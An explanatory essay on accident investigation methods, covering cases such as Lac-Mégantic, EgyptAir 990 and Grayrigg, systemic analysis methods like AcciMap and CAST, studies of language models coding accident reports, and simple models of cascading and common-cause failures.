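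The 1993 crash of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw is a better argument for the method. The official investigators did not list the position of an earth bank or the state of the runway surface among the causes. The Polish authorities controlled both, but the investigators recommended only that they improve weather reporting and describe the bank in the official guide to airports.

The method takes a lot of work. Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer (1997) needed a diagram of 59 events and states for the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The method also cannot supply facts that nobody collected, and Ladkin and Loer concede that logic alone cannot show that the list is complete.

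### A single statement or a list

The US National Transportation Safety Board summarizes its conclusions in a short statement of probable cause. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada publishes an unranked list of causes and contributing factors. Its best-known list concerns the train that destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, a small town in Quebec.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil stopped at Nantes, near Lac-Mégantic, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The driver left it unattended on a slope, with seven hand brakes on and one locomotive running to maintain pressure in the train's air brakes. A faulty repair let oil collect in that locomotive's engine and catch fire. Firefighters shut the engine down, nobody started another locomotive, and air slowly leaked out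 of the brakes until the train rolled away shortly before one in the morning. It derailed on a curve in Lac-Mégantic and the crude oil caught fire, killing 47 people.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors. Some are mechanical. The train began to move when its total braking force fell to about 146,000 pounds. The locomotives' air brakes still supplied 97,400 pounds of that, so the hand brakes were supplying only a third of the force needed to hold the train. Other findings concern the railway, which had trained its crews badly and had a weak safety culture. The last three concern Transport Canada, the regulator, which knew that the railway was changing how it worked but did not supervise it adequately.

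The board also made 16 "findings as to risk", about conditions that could lead to another accident whether or not they had contributed to this one, such as poor planning of routes for dangerous goods. It listed six more findings as "other", including that it could not tell whether running the train with a crew of one had contributed to the accident.

The firefighters' decision to shut down the engine passes the counterfactual test, because the train would have stayed put if they had left it running. The board mentioned the shutdown among the causes, but only as background to what it treated as the real failure, that nobody started another locomotive. Under "other findings" it noted that the firefighters had followed the railway's instructions. So the Canadian investigators also selected among causes, though they did not rank the ones they selected.

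A list of causes makes it harder to overlook the regulator once somebody has blamed the driver, but it doesn't show which causes mattered most, so readers will rank them themselves. Thomas, in *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster*, told readers of a railway magazine that the board had identified two "proximate causes", poor locomotive maintenance and inadequate securing of the train, although the board had not singled out any two. A single statement of cause at least commits the investigators to a view that others can attack, as Ladkin and Loer did.

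Neither format shows how sure the investigators are of each factor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau developed a graded standard for this, which Walker and Bills explained in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). The bureau calls anything that increases risk a safety factor. A safety factor counts as contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the accident would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood above 66 percent, which is stricter than the balance of probabilities in a civil court and much looser than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators can still report a factor that falls short as an "other safety factor" if it is important enough.

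Investigators apply the standard to each link separately, so a whole chain is less certain than any one of its links. If three links each have a 70 percent chance of being right, and the chances are independent, all three are right only about 34 percent of the time. A failing in head office three links back from the crash can therefore count as contributing even though the accident would probably have happened without it. That is acceptable when the aim is to find things worth fixing, but it would be a poor basis for blaming anyone.

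### EgyptAir Flight 990

Egypt had the right to investigate the EgyptAir crash because the aircraft was registered there and fell into international waters, but it asked the Americans to do so. Egyptian experts joined the working groups. *Group Chairman's Aircraft Performance Study* (O'Callaghan, 2000) lists engineers from EgyptAir, the Egyptian aviation authority, Boeing, the engine maker and the US regulator as members of one group. The Egyptian and American investigators had the same recordings but reached different conclusions.

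Both sides agreed on the basic sequence of events. The flight carried two crews, and twenty minutes after take-off a first officer from the relief crew persuaded his colleague to let him take over early. At about 1:48 the captain left for the toilet, and the relief first officer said quietly, "I rely on God." A minute later the autopilot disengaged, the throttles closed and the nose dropped, while he repeated the phrase. The captain returned and asked what was happening. The elevators began to rise, then the left one went up and the right one went down. Somebody cut off the fuel to the engines, and the captain said "Pull with me" several times before the recording ended.

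| Evidence | American reading | Egyptian reading |
|---|---|---|
| The elevators first moved about 3.6 degrees nose-down | A jam would have pushed one of them to about 6 degrees | The 6 degrees was a calculation that tests on a real aircraft did not confirm |
| Sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the right elevator's machinery | Probably damage from the impact or the recovery, with no marks of a jam | Signs of a jam before the impact |
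| The throttles closed just before the dive | There was no operational reason to close them | A pilot who wanted to crash would have added power |
| "I rely on God", eleven times | Calm, and inconsistent with surprise | An everyday phrase, and its rapid repetition suggests stress |
| The elevators split | The captain was pulling and the first officer pushing | Forces near the speed of sound, or the loss of the right elevator |
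| Three unclear syllables before the dive | Unintelligible | "Control it", perhaps from somebody else in the cockpit |

The American investigators, from the NTSB, argued by elimination. They considered many mechanical failures and studied four in depth, each of which required two separate faults. None matched the recorded elevator movements from beginning to end. In a simulator, pilots recovered from the three most severe failures even when they waited 20 seconds before reacting. The board therefore named "the relief first officer's flight control inputs" as the probable cause, and added that it had not determined his reason for making them.

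The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* named no definite cause because the Egyptian team thought the evidence was too weak. The team called a mechanical defect "plausible and likely" and rejected the explanation that the dive was deliberate. It also left open the possibility that the pilot was avoiding another aircraft, which it could not check because the US government had classified some of the radar data.

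Much of the technical dispute was about how far a jammed elevator would move. Three hydraulic actuators drive each elevator, and if two jam while pushing it down, the third resists. The Americans estimated that the net force would equal that of one actuator. The Egyptians used pressures from a Boeing study, which were 2,890 pounds per square inch for each jammed actuator and 3,600 for the working one. They subtracted 3,600 from the jammed actuators' combined 5,780, which left about three quarters of the force of one jammed actuator and therefore a smaller elevator angle than the Americans' estimate.

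On that basis, the Egyptian team found that the right elevator stayed within 0.3 degrees of the predicted position from about 14 seconds into the dive until the aircraft reached 91 percent of the speed of sound. The team could not predict the movement in the first 14 seconds, and nobody had validated data for speeds above 91 percent. The Americans replied that the air loads in their own calculation would have had to be 79 percent greater for a jam to match the first movement. Boeing had flight-test data for the speed at which that movement occurred.

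The American explanation is stronger, mainly because of the timeline. A jam might explain why the elevators moved, but not why the throttles closed a second earlier. The fuel switches moved about six seconds before the captain said "shut the engines", and in between he asked, "Did you shut the engine(s)?" This timing weakens the Egyptian team's view that his command showed the crew shutting down the engines together. The Egyptian team also held its own theory to a lower standard. It required proof of a motive before it would accept that the pilot had acted deliberately, but accepted a mechanical fault as likely because it was consistent with the data.

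But its complaint that the Americans had not explained the pilot's behaviour was fair. The board could describe what he did at the controls but had no idea why he did it, so its finding was never going to persuade his colleagues or his government. Learmount, who compared the two reports for *Flight International*, thought the two sides would never agree.

Each side had reason to accuse the other of deciding too early. Egypt complained that American officials, relying on a bad translation, had leaked the suicide theory less than two days after recovering the recorders. But six months after the crash, the first objective in the Egyptian Delegation's *Presentation for Flight MS 990 Accident* (2000) was to "confirm" that the first officer had not committed suicide. Investigators from the two countries disagreed again over a Boeing 737 that crashed into the Red Sea in 2004. According to FlightGlobal's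 *Egyptians highlight variety of possible technical failings*, the Americans blamed a disoriented pilot, while the Egyptians listed possible technical faults.

The Egyptian theory still made other aircraft safer, since a team can find a real hazard even if it is wrong about the cause of a crash. At Egypt's urging, the US regulator looked into the 767's elevator rivets. Lopez and Norris reported that in Boeing's laboratory tests a failed part stayed rigid when it should have turned freely, so the standard inspection would have missed it. The regulator ordered new inspections, which found more than 152 defective rivets by Egypt's count.

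### Hindsight, stopping points and search habits

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which the people involved did not know when they acted. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing the outcome affects judgement, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. His volunteers read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the outcome, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had occurred.

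Readers who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57 percent. The effect also appeared for a Gurkha victory, which never took place. Readers who did not know the outcome gave it 21 percent, and those who believed it had happened gave it 38 percent. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, but they could not disregard it.

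These were students reading a page of history, while investigators are professionals with months to study a crash, but there is little reason to think that experience removes the habit. Anyone who knows that the DC-10's slats had retracted will find it hard to see why its pilots slowed down. The EgyptAir simulator flights raise the same doubt, because pilots who deliberately wait 20 seconds before reacting know that something is about to fail.

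Investigators usually counter hindsight bias by reconstructing, moment by moment, what the crew could see and hear, and judging their decisions only by that. Explaining how events might have turned out differently also helps. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that people who did this for the results of experiments showed less hindsight bias, though it did not disappear.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that no chain of causes has a natural end. Investigators stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of fault that seems to explain the accident, or when they reach something they know how to fix. For a long time they stopped at "pilot error". Ladkin and Loer note that design improved once people began asking why pilots made such errors.

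The Lac-Mégantic findings go much further back, to limited auditing by the regulator, Transport Canada, but one could still reasonably ask why it audited so little. Investigators have to stop somewhere, but they can choose the rule for stopping beforehand. For example, they can decide to continue until they reach an organisation with the power to change the condition, and then state in the report where they stopped and why.

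The method investigators use also influences which causes they find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight relied on the same kind of accident model, which assumes that causes combine along a chain and get past weakened barriers. The manuals directed investigators towards people, technology, organisation and information. An investigator who follows such a manual will tend to report causes of those kinds, and managers will then fix what is reported. The researchers studied only the manuals, so they did not measure how often investigators missed something by following them. Experienced investigators may well depart from the manual.

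The common advice is to use more than one method and to assign someone to pursue a rival explanation. The Egyptian team did this in the EgyptAir investigation, though it was hardly neutral. The team said that nobody had planned to examine the elevator rivets under a microscope until one of its members insisted on it in January 2000.

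## Methods for analysing accidents across a whole system

The accident model behind those eight manuals closely resembles the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason published in 1990. Reason's model became the most popular account of how accidents happen, and other researchers have since developed rivals. All these methods are meant to cover a whole system, including its staff, managers, regulators and equipment. But they rest on different ideas of what an accident is, so an investigator who switches between them will look for different evidence and may recommend different changes.

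*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares three of the methods by applying each to the same derailment.

### The derailment at Grayrigg

On 23 February 2007, a Virgin express train from London to Glasgow ran over a set of points near Grayrigg, in north-west England, at 95 miles an hour. All nine vehicles left the track and eight fell down an embankment. One passenger died, and 28 passengers and two crew members were seriously injured. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published its findings twenty months later.

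Points are the movable rails that send a train from one track to another. Two switch rails slide between two fixed rails, and steel stretcher bars hold the switch rails the right distance apart. According to RAIB's *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008), the bolts on one of these bars came undone. The points also had a gap of about 8 millimetres where the maintenance instructions specified 1.5, so once the bar was loose, one switch rail settled where passing wheels could hit it. Over at least eleven days, the blows destroyed the remaining bars or their joints. The rail could then move freely, and a train's left-hand wheels went down the wrong side of it.

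An inspection on Sunday 18 February should have revealed the damage. The local track supervisor had planned a different inspection for that day, but agreed the Monday before to combine it with the weekly check, which covered a longer stretch of track that included the points. By Sunday he had forgotten about the extra stretch. RAIB concluded that the failed joint, the wrong gap and the missed inspection were all necessary for the accident, so each passes the counterfactual test.

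RAIB also looked at Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks. The company had about 13,500 switches of this design, considered them low-risk, and had no systematic way of finding out how their components performed. After seven people died at Potters Bar in 2002 in an accident involving a different type of switch, an investigation board recommended that Network Rail base its maintenance on an understanding of each design and its risks. Network Rail agreed, but did not treat existing switches like those at Grayrigg as a priority, according to RAIB's summary of its investigation, *Report 20/2008* (2008).

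### Swiss cheese and HFACS

Reason pictured a system's barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes where the barrier is weak. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it, but an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are "active failures" by people at the front line, such as the forgotten inspection. Others are much older and come from managers' decisions, such as Network Rail's low estimate of the risk.

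The picture is easy to remember, but it gives an investigator no method for finding the holes or working out why they lined up. Critics have also argued that it treats an accident too much as a sequence and neglects how parts of a system affect one another. These critics include Nancy Leveson and Erik Hollnagel, who each developed a rival method. Reason replied in 2006 that he had never meant it as a detailed method of analysis. Hollnagel co-wrote that reply, so the two sides disagree less than their books suggest.

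Investigators who like the model use a more detailed version of it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's version has five levels: the events of the accident, individual actions, local conditions, risk controls and organisational influences. The analyst picks out everything in the evidence that increased the risk, places each item at its level on one large chart, and draws arrows from each item to those it influenced.

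Peter Underwood drew such a chart for Grayrigg from RAIB's report, adding a sixth level for the regulator. It contains few individual actions but many local conditions and inadequate risk controls. Network Rail's approach to managing maintenance had weakened many of those controls. The chart makes the supervisor's lapse easier to understand because it also shows that restricted track access and short winter days left him little time, and that nobody at the review meeting noticed the omission. But every box on the chart is an event or a condition, so it doesn't show who reported to whom or what information the managers lacked.

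The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's slices into a list of codes. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation around 2000. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, count it among the most widely adopted frameworks for analysing accident causes. It has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Each level is divided into standard categories, so unsafe acts, for example, include errors of skill, errors of judgement and known deviations from the rules. The analyst reads an account of the accident and assigns the codes for the categories that apply.

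At Grayrigg, a coder would probably put the forgotten inspection under unsafe acts, the lack of daylight under preconditions, and Network Rail's poor understanding of its own points under organisational influences. Codes are useful because analysts can count them. A railway that has coded a thousand incidents can check whether poor supervision is becoming more common, which would be very hard to do with a thousand separate charts. However, codes don't record how one factor led to another. HFACS also has no obvious code for a bolted joint that can't hold its load, because it classifies human and organisational failings.

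### AcciMap

Jens Rasmussen, who had argued that no chain of causes has a natural end, introduced the AcciMap method in 1997. In his view, an accident happens when people lose control of a dangerous physical process, and everyone from government ministers to machine operators influences that control. Over months or years, many people trying to do their normal jobs create the conditions for an accident, and then an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets it off.

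An AcciMap is a single diagram with six levels. From top to bottom, they are government; regulators; company management; technical and operational management; physical events and people's actions; and equipment and surroundings. The analyst starts from the critical event, which at Grayrigg was the train passing over the failed points, and collects the decisions, actions and conditions that led to it. The analyst puts each one on the level where it belongs and draws arrows to its consequences. Anything that needs no further explanation is labelled a precondition, to show where the analysis stops.

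In his AcciMap of Grayrigg, Patrick Waterson recorded five human activities at the level of physical events and actions, which concerned the reuse of old fasteners and undetected faults. The higher levels show how local decisions about track access reduced the time for inspections, and how senior managers' decisions about risk assessment and maintenance affected several lower levels.

The top level of the diagram is empty because RAIB's report contained nothing about national government for Waterson to put there. The empty level is useful because it shows how far up the investigation went, though it doesn't show whether the investigators should have gone further.

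Neither an AcciMap nor the Australian chart, whose format the bureau took from AcciMap, is designed to show missing feedback, such as a manager never hearing that bolts kept coming loose. Rasmussen and Inge Svedung had devised two companion diagrams, one of the people and organisations involved and one of the communication between them. Underwood and Waterson thought these could show missing feedback, but only with much extra work.

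### STAMP and CAST

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. A deep fryer's thermostat is a simple controller that measures the temperature of the oil and switches the heat on or off. If its sensor sticks at a low reading, the thermostat will keep the heat on even when the oil is smoking. In her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), people and organisations are controllers too. Each gives instructions to the level below, receives feedback from it, and relies on a "process model", its own picture of what is happening there. The controls are meant to enforce safety constraints, such as a rule that maintenance must correct any defect in the points. Accidents happen when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, which can happen even if every component works as its designer intended.

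The method for investigating accidents with this model is Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST). It has nine steps, which analysts don't have to follow in order. Underwood applied the first eight steps to Grayrigg.

1. Identify the system and the hazard. He chose the British railway, and a derailment caused by failed points.
2. State the safety constraints. The parts of the points had to stay within their design limits, and maintenance and repair had to correct any defects.
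3. Draw the control structure, showing who was responsible for enforcing the constraints, what instructions they could give and what feedback they got.
4. List the events leading up to the loss. His list starts with an inspection on 1 December 2006 that found loose bolts elsewhere on the same points.
5. Analyse the physical failure.
6. Work upwards through the control structure, establishing what each controller decided and why. Asking for the reasons is also some protection against hindsight bias.
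7. Look for failures of coordination and communication. Nobody had trained the maintenance teams in the correct gap, and the signalling system could not detect that the points had failed.
8. Find out how the system had changed over time. Network Rail had changed its organisation a great deal since taking over the tracks in 2002, but Underwood could not tell whether this had made an accident more likely.
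9. Recommend changes, which was outside the scope of the study.

CAST is most useful for analysing failures of information. After the missed inspection, somebody updated the maintenance records to show that it had taken place, so anyone who consulted them would have been misinformed about the track. A chart of factors would show the false record as one box among dozens, whereas a CAST analyst has to ask which controllers relied on it and what else could have corrected the error.

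Even so, a good method doesn't guarantee that the analyst will use all the evidence. RAIB's timeline includes recordings by two measuring trains. Data from 12 February showed that wheels were already hitting the switch rail, and pictures from 21 February, two days before the derailment, showed that the joints of a second bar were missing. Underwood and Waterson's timeline leaves out both recordings, although a recorded warning that led to no repair is the kind of failure CAST is meant to expose.

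Analysts have also used CAST to study the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). This wide range is a reason for some caution. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a critique of how AI researchers borrow from safety engineering, warns that an analysis is "only valid inside the frame it draws". People may more easily mistake an analysis for proof that a system is safe when it is more detailed inside that frame.

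The Grayrigg derailment shows how much an analysis can leave out because of its scope. All the reading-light panels in the leading vehicle came loose and probably caused some of the injuries. None of the three analyses includes this, because Underwood and Waterson covered only what happened before the derailment.

### The objection about accountability

A diagram that links a derailment to a supervisor, his managers, their managers and a regulator can seem to excuse all of them. People who have lost a relative may well feel that if everyone contributed, nobody will answer for it. CAST is more open to this complaint than most methods because Leveson designed it to explain how and why an accident happened without assigning blame.

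At Grayrigg, however, Network Rail was held to account even though RAIB analysed the system and blamed nobody in its report. The company had accepted responsibility and apologised by September 2007, and its chief executive repeated this in the company's *GRAYRIGG DERAILMENT* (2007). The regulator served two improvement notices on the company, which later received the largest fine since the regulator's creation. The notices and the fine were separate from RAIB's investigation.

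*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record of what each machine did when robots or AI agents cause harm. Safety analysts could learn from the record without blaming anyone, and courts and insurers could use it to work out who was responsible and for how much. Using the same evidence for both purposes seems reasonable for machine logs, but not for witness interviews, which need more protection.

The objection is stronger when the diagram is vague. RAIB had summarised many decisions as Network Rail's "management arrangements", so Underwood had to merge the company's higher levels into one component called "Network Rail management". The diagram therefore did not show which department should have acted. A full control structure would make responsibility clearer, because it lists what each controller was supposed to do. Underwood and Waterson also cite a warning about the opposite danger, that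 investigators who apply the Swiss cheese model too rigidly may attribute everything to senior managers and overlook what front-line staff did.

### FRAM

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from work that goes well. In his view, people constantly adjust what they do to suit the time, tools and staff they have, and work usually succeeds because of these adjustments. Now and then, ordinary variations in several tasks coincide and reinforce one another, producing a result far outside the normal range. Hollnagel took the idea of resonance from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can send a swing very high.

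The analyst first lists the system's functions, which are the tasks somebody or something must carry out. For each one, the analyst describes what starts it, what it produces, what must be in place beforehand, what resources it needs, what controls it and how much time it has. What one task produces may start another task or be a resource for it, so the descriptions form a network, which analysts usually draw as linked hexagons. The analyst then considers how each task varies in practice, for example by finishing late or being done imprecisely, and looks for places where variations in linked tasks could combine. Finally, the analyst suggests how to monitor or dampen those variations.

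A FRAM analyst might start on Grayrigg with the supervisor's decision to combine two inspections, a sensible adjustment to a shortage of staff and track time. It became dangerous because maintenance teams probably also varied in how often they tightened loose fasteners. They were expected to do this on their visits, but Network Rail did not record the work, so RAIB could not establish how often they had done it, if at all. Careful tightening might have compensated for one missed inspection, just as regular inspections can compensate for irregular tightening.

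The method helps explain how reasonable behaviour ended in a derailment. It is less useful to an engineer deciding which part to redesign, and in its basic form it doesn't measure how much variation is too much. Managers and regulators appear in the network only if the analyst thinks to include their work as functions.

### Choosing between them, and the objection about time

Underwood and Waterson concluded that all three methods they applied to the Grayrigg accident can be used to analyse the whole system. The methods differ mainly in what the analyst has to record.

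| | Australian version of Swiss cheese | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missed inspection | An individual action, with the local conditions that encouraged it | An action, influenced by decisions higher up about track access | A failure of control, with the reasons for it and its context |
| Network Rail's managers | An approach to maintenance that weakened many risk controls | Decisions with consequences on lower levels | A controller with duties, instructions and feedback |
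| Hard to see | The system's structure and missing feedback | The system's structure and missing feedback | The whole accident at a glance |
| Output | One colour-coded chart | One chart in six levels | Several documents, some of them mostly text |
| Time taken | About half as long as CAST | About half as long as CAST | About twice as long as either of the others |

A common objection to methods like CAST is that they take too much time and are for academics, and that working investigators rarely use them. Underwood and Waterson agreed that practitioners had not widely adopted the newer methods. Investigators work under commercial and legal pressure, and they often need findings that fit the categories in their databases. A consultant may also be reluctant to try an unfamiliar method in front of a client. Underwood and Waterson thought that the Australian model suited investigators and that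 STAMP might suit researchers better.

The objection is weaker than it looks, at least on time. The estimate for CAST comes from one person analysing one finished report. A real investigation also includes fieldwork, laboratory tests and interviews, so doubling the analysis time would not double the length of the investigation. AcciMap took no longer than the Australian model, a method of the same general kind that a national board has used routinely since 2002.

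CAST uses the same control diagrams as STPA, a related method for finding hazards before an accident happens. A company that has already carried out an STPA can therefore begin a CAST investigation with its diagrams ready.

### Whether different analysts reach the same result

If two competent people use the same method on the same accident and find different causes, the result depends on who did the work. Researchers have rarely tested whether this happens.

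Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP on a New Zealand accident in which six students and their teacher drowned while walking through a river gorge. The results differed significantly, but a different analyst used each method, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to the method. The researchers recommended adding a standard list of failure modes for each industry to AcciMap, which would combine its view of the whole system with some of the consistency of HFACS codes.

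Checking whether a method gives consistent results requires at least two people to use it. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry. Two used AcciMap and two used STAMP.

| Comparison | Overlap in causal factors |
|---|---|
| STAMP with STAMP | 65% |
| AcciMap with AcciMap | 38% |
| One method with the other | As low as 8% |

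Filho and colleagues attributed STAMP's better result to its more structured procedure. This is plausible, but with only two analyses per method, one unusual analyst could have produced the whole difference. They also used the overlap between methods to measure validity, meaning whether a method finds the true causes, but overlap is a poor measure of this. Analysts using the two methods look for different kinds of things, so their lists could both be right even if they differ. The lists could also agree because they contain the same mistakes.

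Hulme, Stanton and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024). For AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, they measured how well different analysts agreed with one another and how well the same analyst's results agreed on different occasions. Agreement between analysts was weak to moderate for all three methods, but significantly better for CAST than for the other two. The methods did not differ meaningfully in how consistent analysts were with themselves. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, the same team compared such analyses with an expert's and found that none of the three methods reached a satisfactory level of validity.

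These results fit Underwood and Waterson's earlier judgement, which they had made without a formal test. They had rated STAMP's reliability as moderate and AcciMap's as low, mainly because Leveson's instructions for STAMP are more detailed.

How much the disagreement matters depends on what the analysis is for. Someone looking for ways to make a railway safer may learn more from two analysts who find different hazards than from two who find the same ones, if the hazards are real. Disagreement on this scale is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to know whether poor supervision causes more accidents than it did ten years ago, because a change of analysts could look like a trend. A board can have a second person review each analysis and discuss any disagreements, as Underwood and Waterson did with each other's work. That catches mistakes, but it doesn't show that another pair of analysts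 would have reached the same conclusions.

### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of accident reports by hand is slow, so several research groups have tried using language models, mostly with HFACS. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, used the US transportation board's accounts of general aviation accidents, which mostly involve small private aircraft. For each of 100 accidents, the models chose from ten codes for unsafe acts and their preconditions. The researchers left out the two higher levels of HFACS because organisational factors rarely come up in private flying. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well models code those levels, which matter most in a case like Grayrigg.

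| Model | Every code right | At least one code right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training for the task | 4% | 74% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training for the task | 18% | 88% |

Both columns are poor guides to how useful the models would be, because getting every code right is a very strict test and getting just one right is very easy. The trained model found 69 percent of the codes in the reference answers, and about half of the codes it assigned were correct. Ahmadi and colleagues gave no score for human coders on the same accidents, so it is hard to say how bad this is. The models were also small or inexpensive ones from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better. *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (2025) found that a language model with the HFACS categories built into its instructions did better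 than human experts at inferring certain kinds of human error.

A language model may identify the right kind of cause without finding the evidence for it. *ConstructCIE* (2026) reports a test on accounts of construction accidents. For behavioural factors, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.1 percent when it only had to match keywords, but 38.6 percent when it had to extract the exact words from the account. The exact words matter to an investigator because a colleague can check them.

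Models can also give a false cause based on an irrelevant detail. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes an explosion on a ship with a drunk crew. A model working alone gave alcohol vapour as the source of ignition, but it correctly identified propane gas when the researchers supplied it with records of similar accidents. Supplying these records is a sensible remedy, but it could worsen investigators' search habits, because a model that relies on past cases may be slow to recognise a cause that nobody has recorded before.

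For now, researchers mostly propose such tools as aids for human analysts. In *Automating HFACS-Based Mishap Analysis Using AI-Assisted Text Classification*, Plioutsias and Sarkar (2026) built a simpler program that matches patterns in the text of official reports and suggests HFACS codes for an investigator to review. They found that it handled meaning and context poorly, and recommended it only for early sorting. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton used ChatGPT and Google's chatbot to work through examples from health care and aviation, and described their findings as exploratory.

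*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) goes further and describes a system in which AI agents do most of the analysis of software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. AI agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits, as human investigators sometimes do, so the designers give each fault to several agents that work separately and use different techniques. An explanation ranks higher if more than one agent arrives at it. The value of this agreement depends on how independent the agents are. If they all run on the same model, they may make the same mistake even with different techniques. Using models from different developers would probably help, though these may have been trained on much of the same text.

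## How failures spread from one part of a system to another

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail for one shared reason, without one triggering another, as when a flood disables both pumps in a basement. In a cascading failure, one part's failure triggers others, as when one pump breaks and the other burns out doing the work of two. When several AI agents make the same mistake because they run on the same model, engineers would call it a common-cause failure.

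Many accidents involve separate failures that happen to coincide. In the 2007 Grayrigg derailment, bolts had come loose and a supervisor forgot an inspection, but neither failure caused the other. Investigators need to work out how failures are related, because the remedies differ. For example, adding a third pump in a basement gives some protection if the bearings in another pump wear out, but none if a flood disables all three.

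Some failures fit two of these descriptions. The container ship Dali, which destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, was running on two diesel generators, and one pump supplied fuel to both. A power cut stopped the pump, and two minutes later both generators faltered for lack of fuel. This was a common-cause failure of the generators, because neither brought down the other. In the ship as a whole, it was also part of a cascade that ran from the power cut through the pump to the generators. Both descriptions are useful, because the first suggests giving each generator its own pump and the second suggests a pump that restarts by itself.

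### Four mechanisms

In August 2003 a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. According to the investigators' early account, reported in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, it began near Cleveland, Ohio, when a high-voltage line shut down at 3:06 p.m. Another line nearby, probably carrying some of the lost line's load, then sagged into a tree and shut down too. Current heats a power line and makes the metal expand, so a line that takes on extra load hangs lower. Each shutdown shifts load onto the remaining lines, so the failures can continue without anybody making a further mistake.

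Parts that look independent may also share something that few people know about. The Dali had four generators, but the two in use that night depended on a single fuel pump, and the company's managers ashore did not know that the crew was using it.

Protective devices can also spread a failure. A circuit breaker or an automatic shutdown protects a piece of equipment by cutting it off from the rest of the system. Its designer chooses the threshold to suit that equipment, but the system may need the equipment most just when the device removes it. An automatic device stopped the Dali's main engine even though nothing was wrong with the engine.

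Finally, operators can lose track of the system's state. Seconds after the Dali's lights went out, the senior pilot asked whether the ship still had steering. The second mate and the helmsman said that it did, although none of the three steering pumps had power. In STAMP terms, their process model was wrong, which can lead people to do the wrong thing, or to do nothing because they think all is well.

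### Two small models

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Suppose that each failure triggers λ (lambda) further failures on average. One initial failure then triggers λ more, and those trigger λ² more. The average total is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ) if λ is below 1.

| λ | Average total number of failures | Cascades that stop at the initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
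| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The last column also assumes that the number of further failures each failure triggers follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent rare events. The column shows why λ is hard to judge from experience. At λ = 0.99, about half of all cascades end after one or two failures, but a few enormous ones bring the average up to 100. An operator could see dozens of harmless faults and conclude that the system contains them well. When λ is above 1, a cascade may still end by chance, but otherwise it continues until nothing is left to fail.

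In the model, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the average damage, which is as effective as preventing half of all initial failures.

Real systems violate three assumptions of the branching process: that λ is the same for every failure at every stage, that failures trigger others independently, and that the number of parts is unlimited. For example, a grid that has already lost several lines is weaker, so λ tends to rise during a cascade, and an estimate of λ from small faults will be too low for large ones.

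Common-cause failures need a different model, usually the beta-factor model. Take two backups that each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a flood or a wrong instruction in the maintenance manual. This share is called beta. The probability that a shared cause disables both is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The probability that their remaining failures coincide is (0.9 × 0.01)², or 0.000081. The sum is 0.001081, about 1 in 925, so both backups fail more than ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

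Adding a third identical backup hardly helps if one cause can disable them all. If each backup fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if a tenth of each backup's failures come from a shared cause (a beta of 0.1), all three fail together about 1 time in 999. Keeping two backups and reducing beta to 0.01, for example by buying them from different makers, lowers the chance that both fail to about 1 in 5,050.

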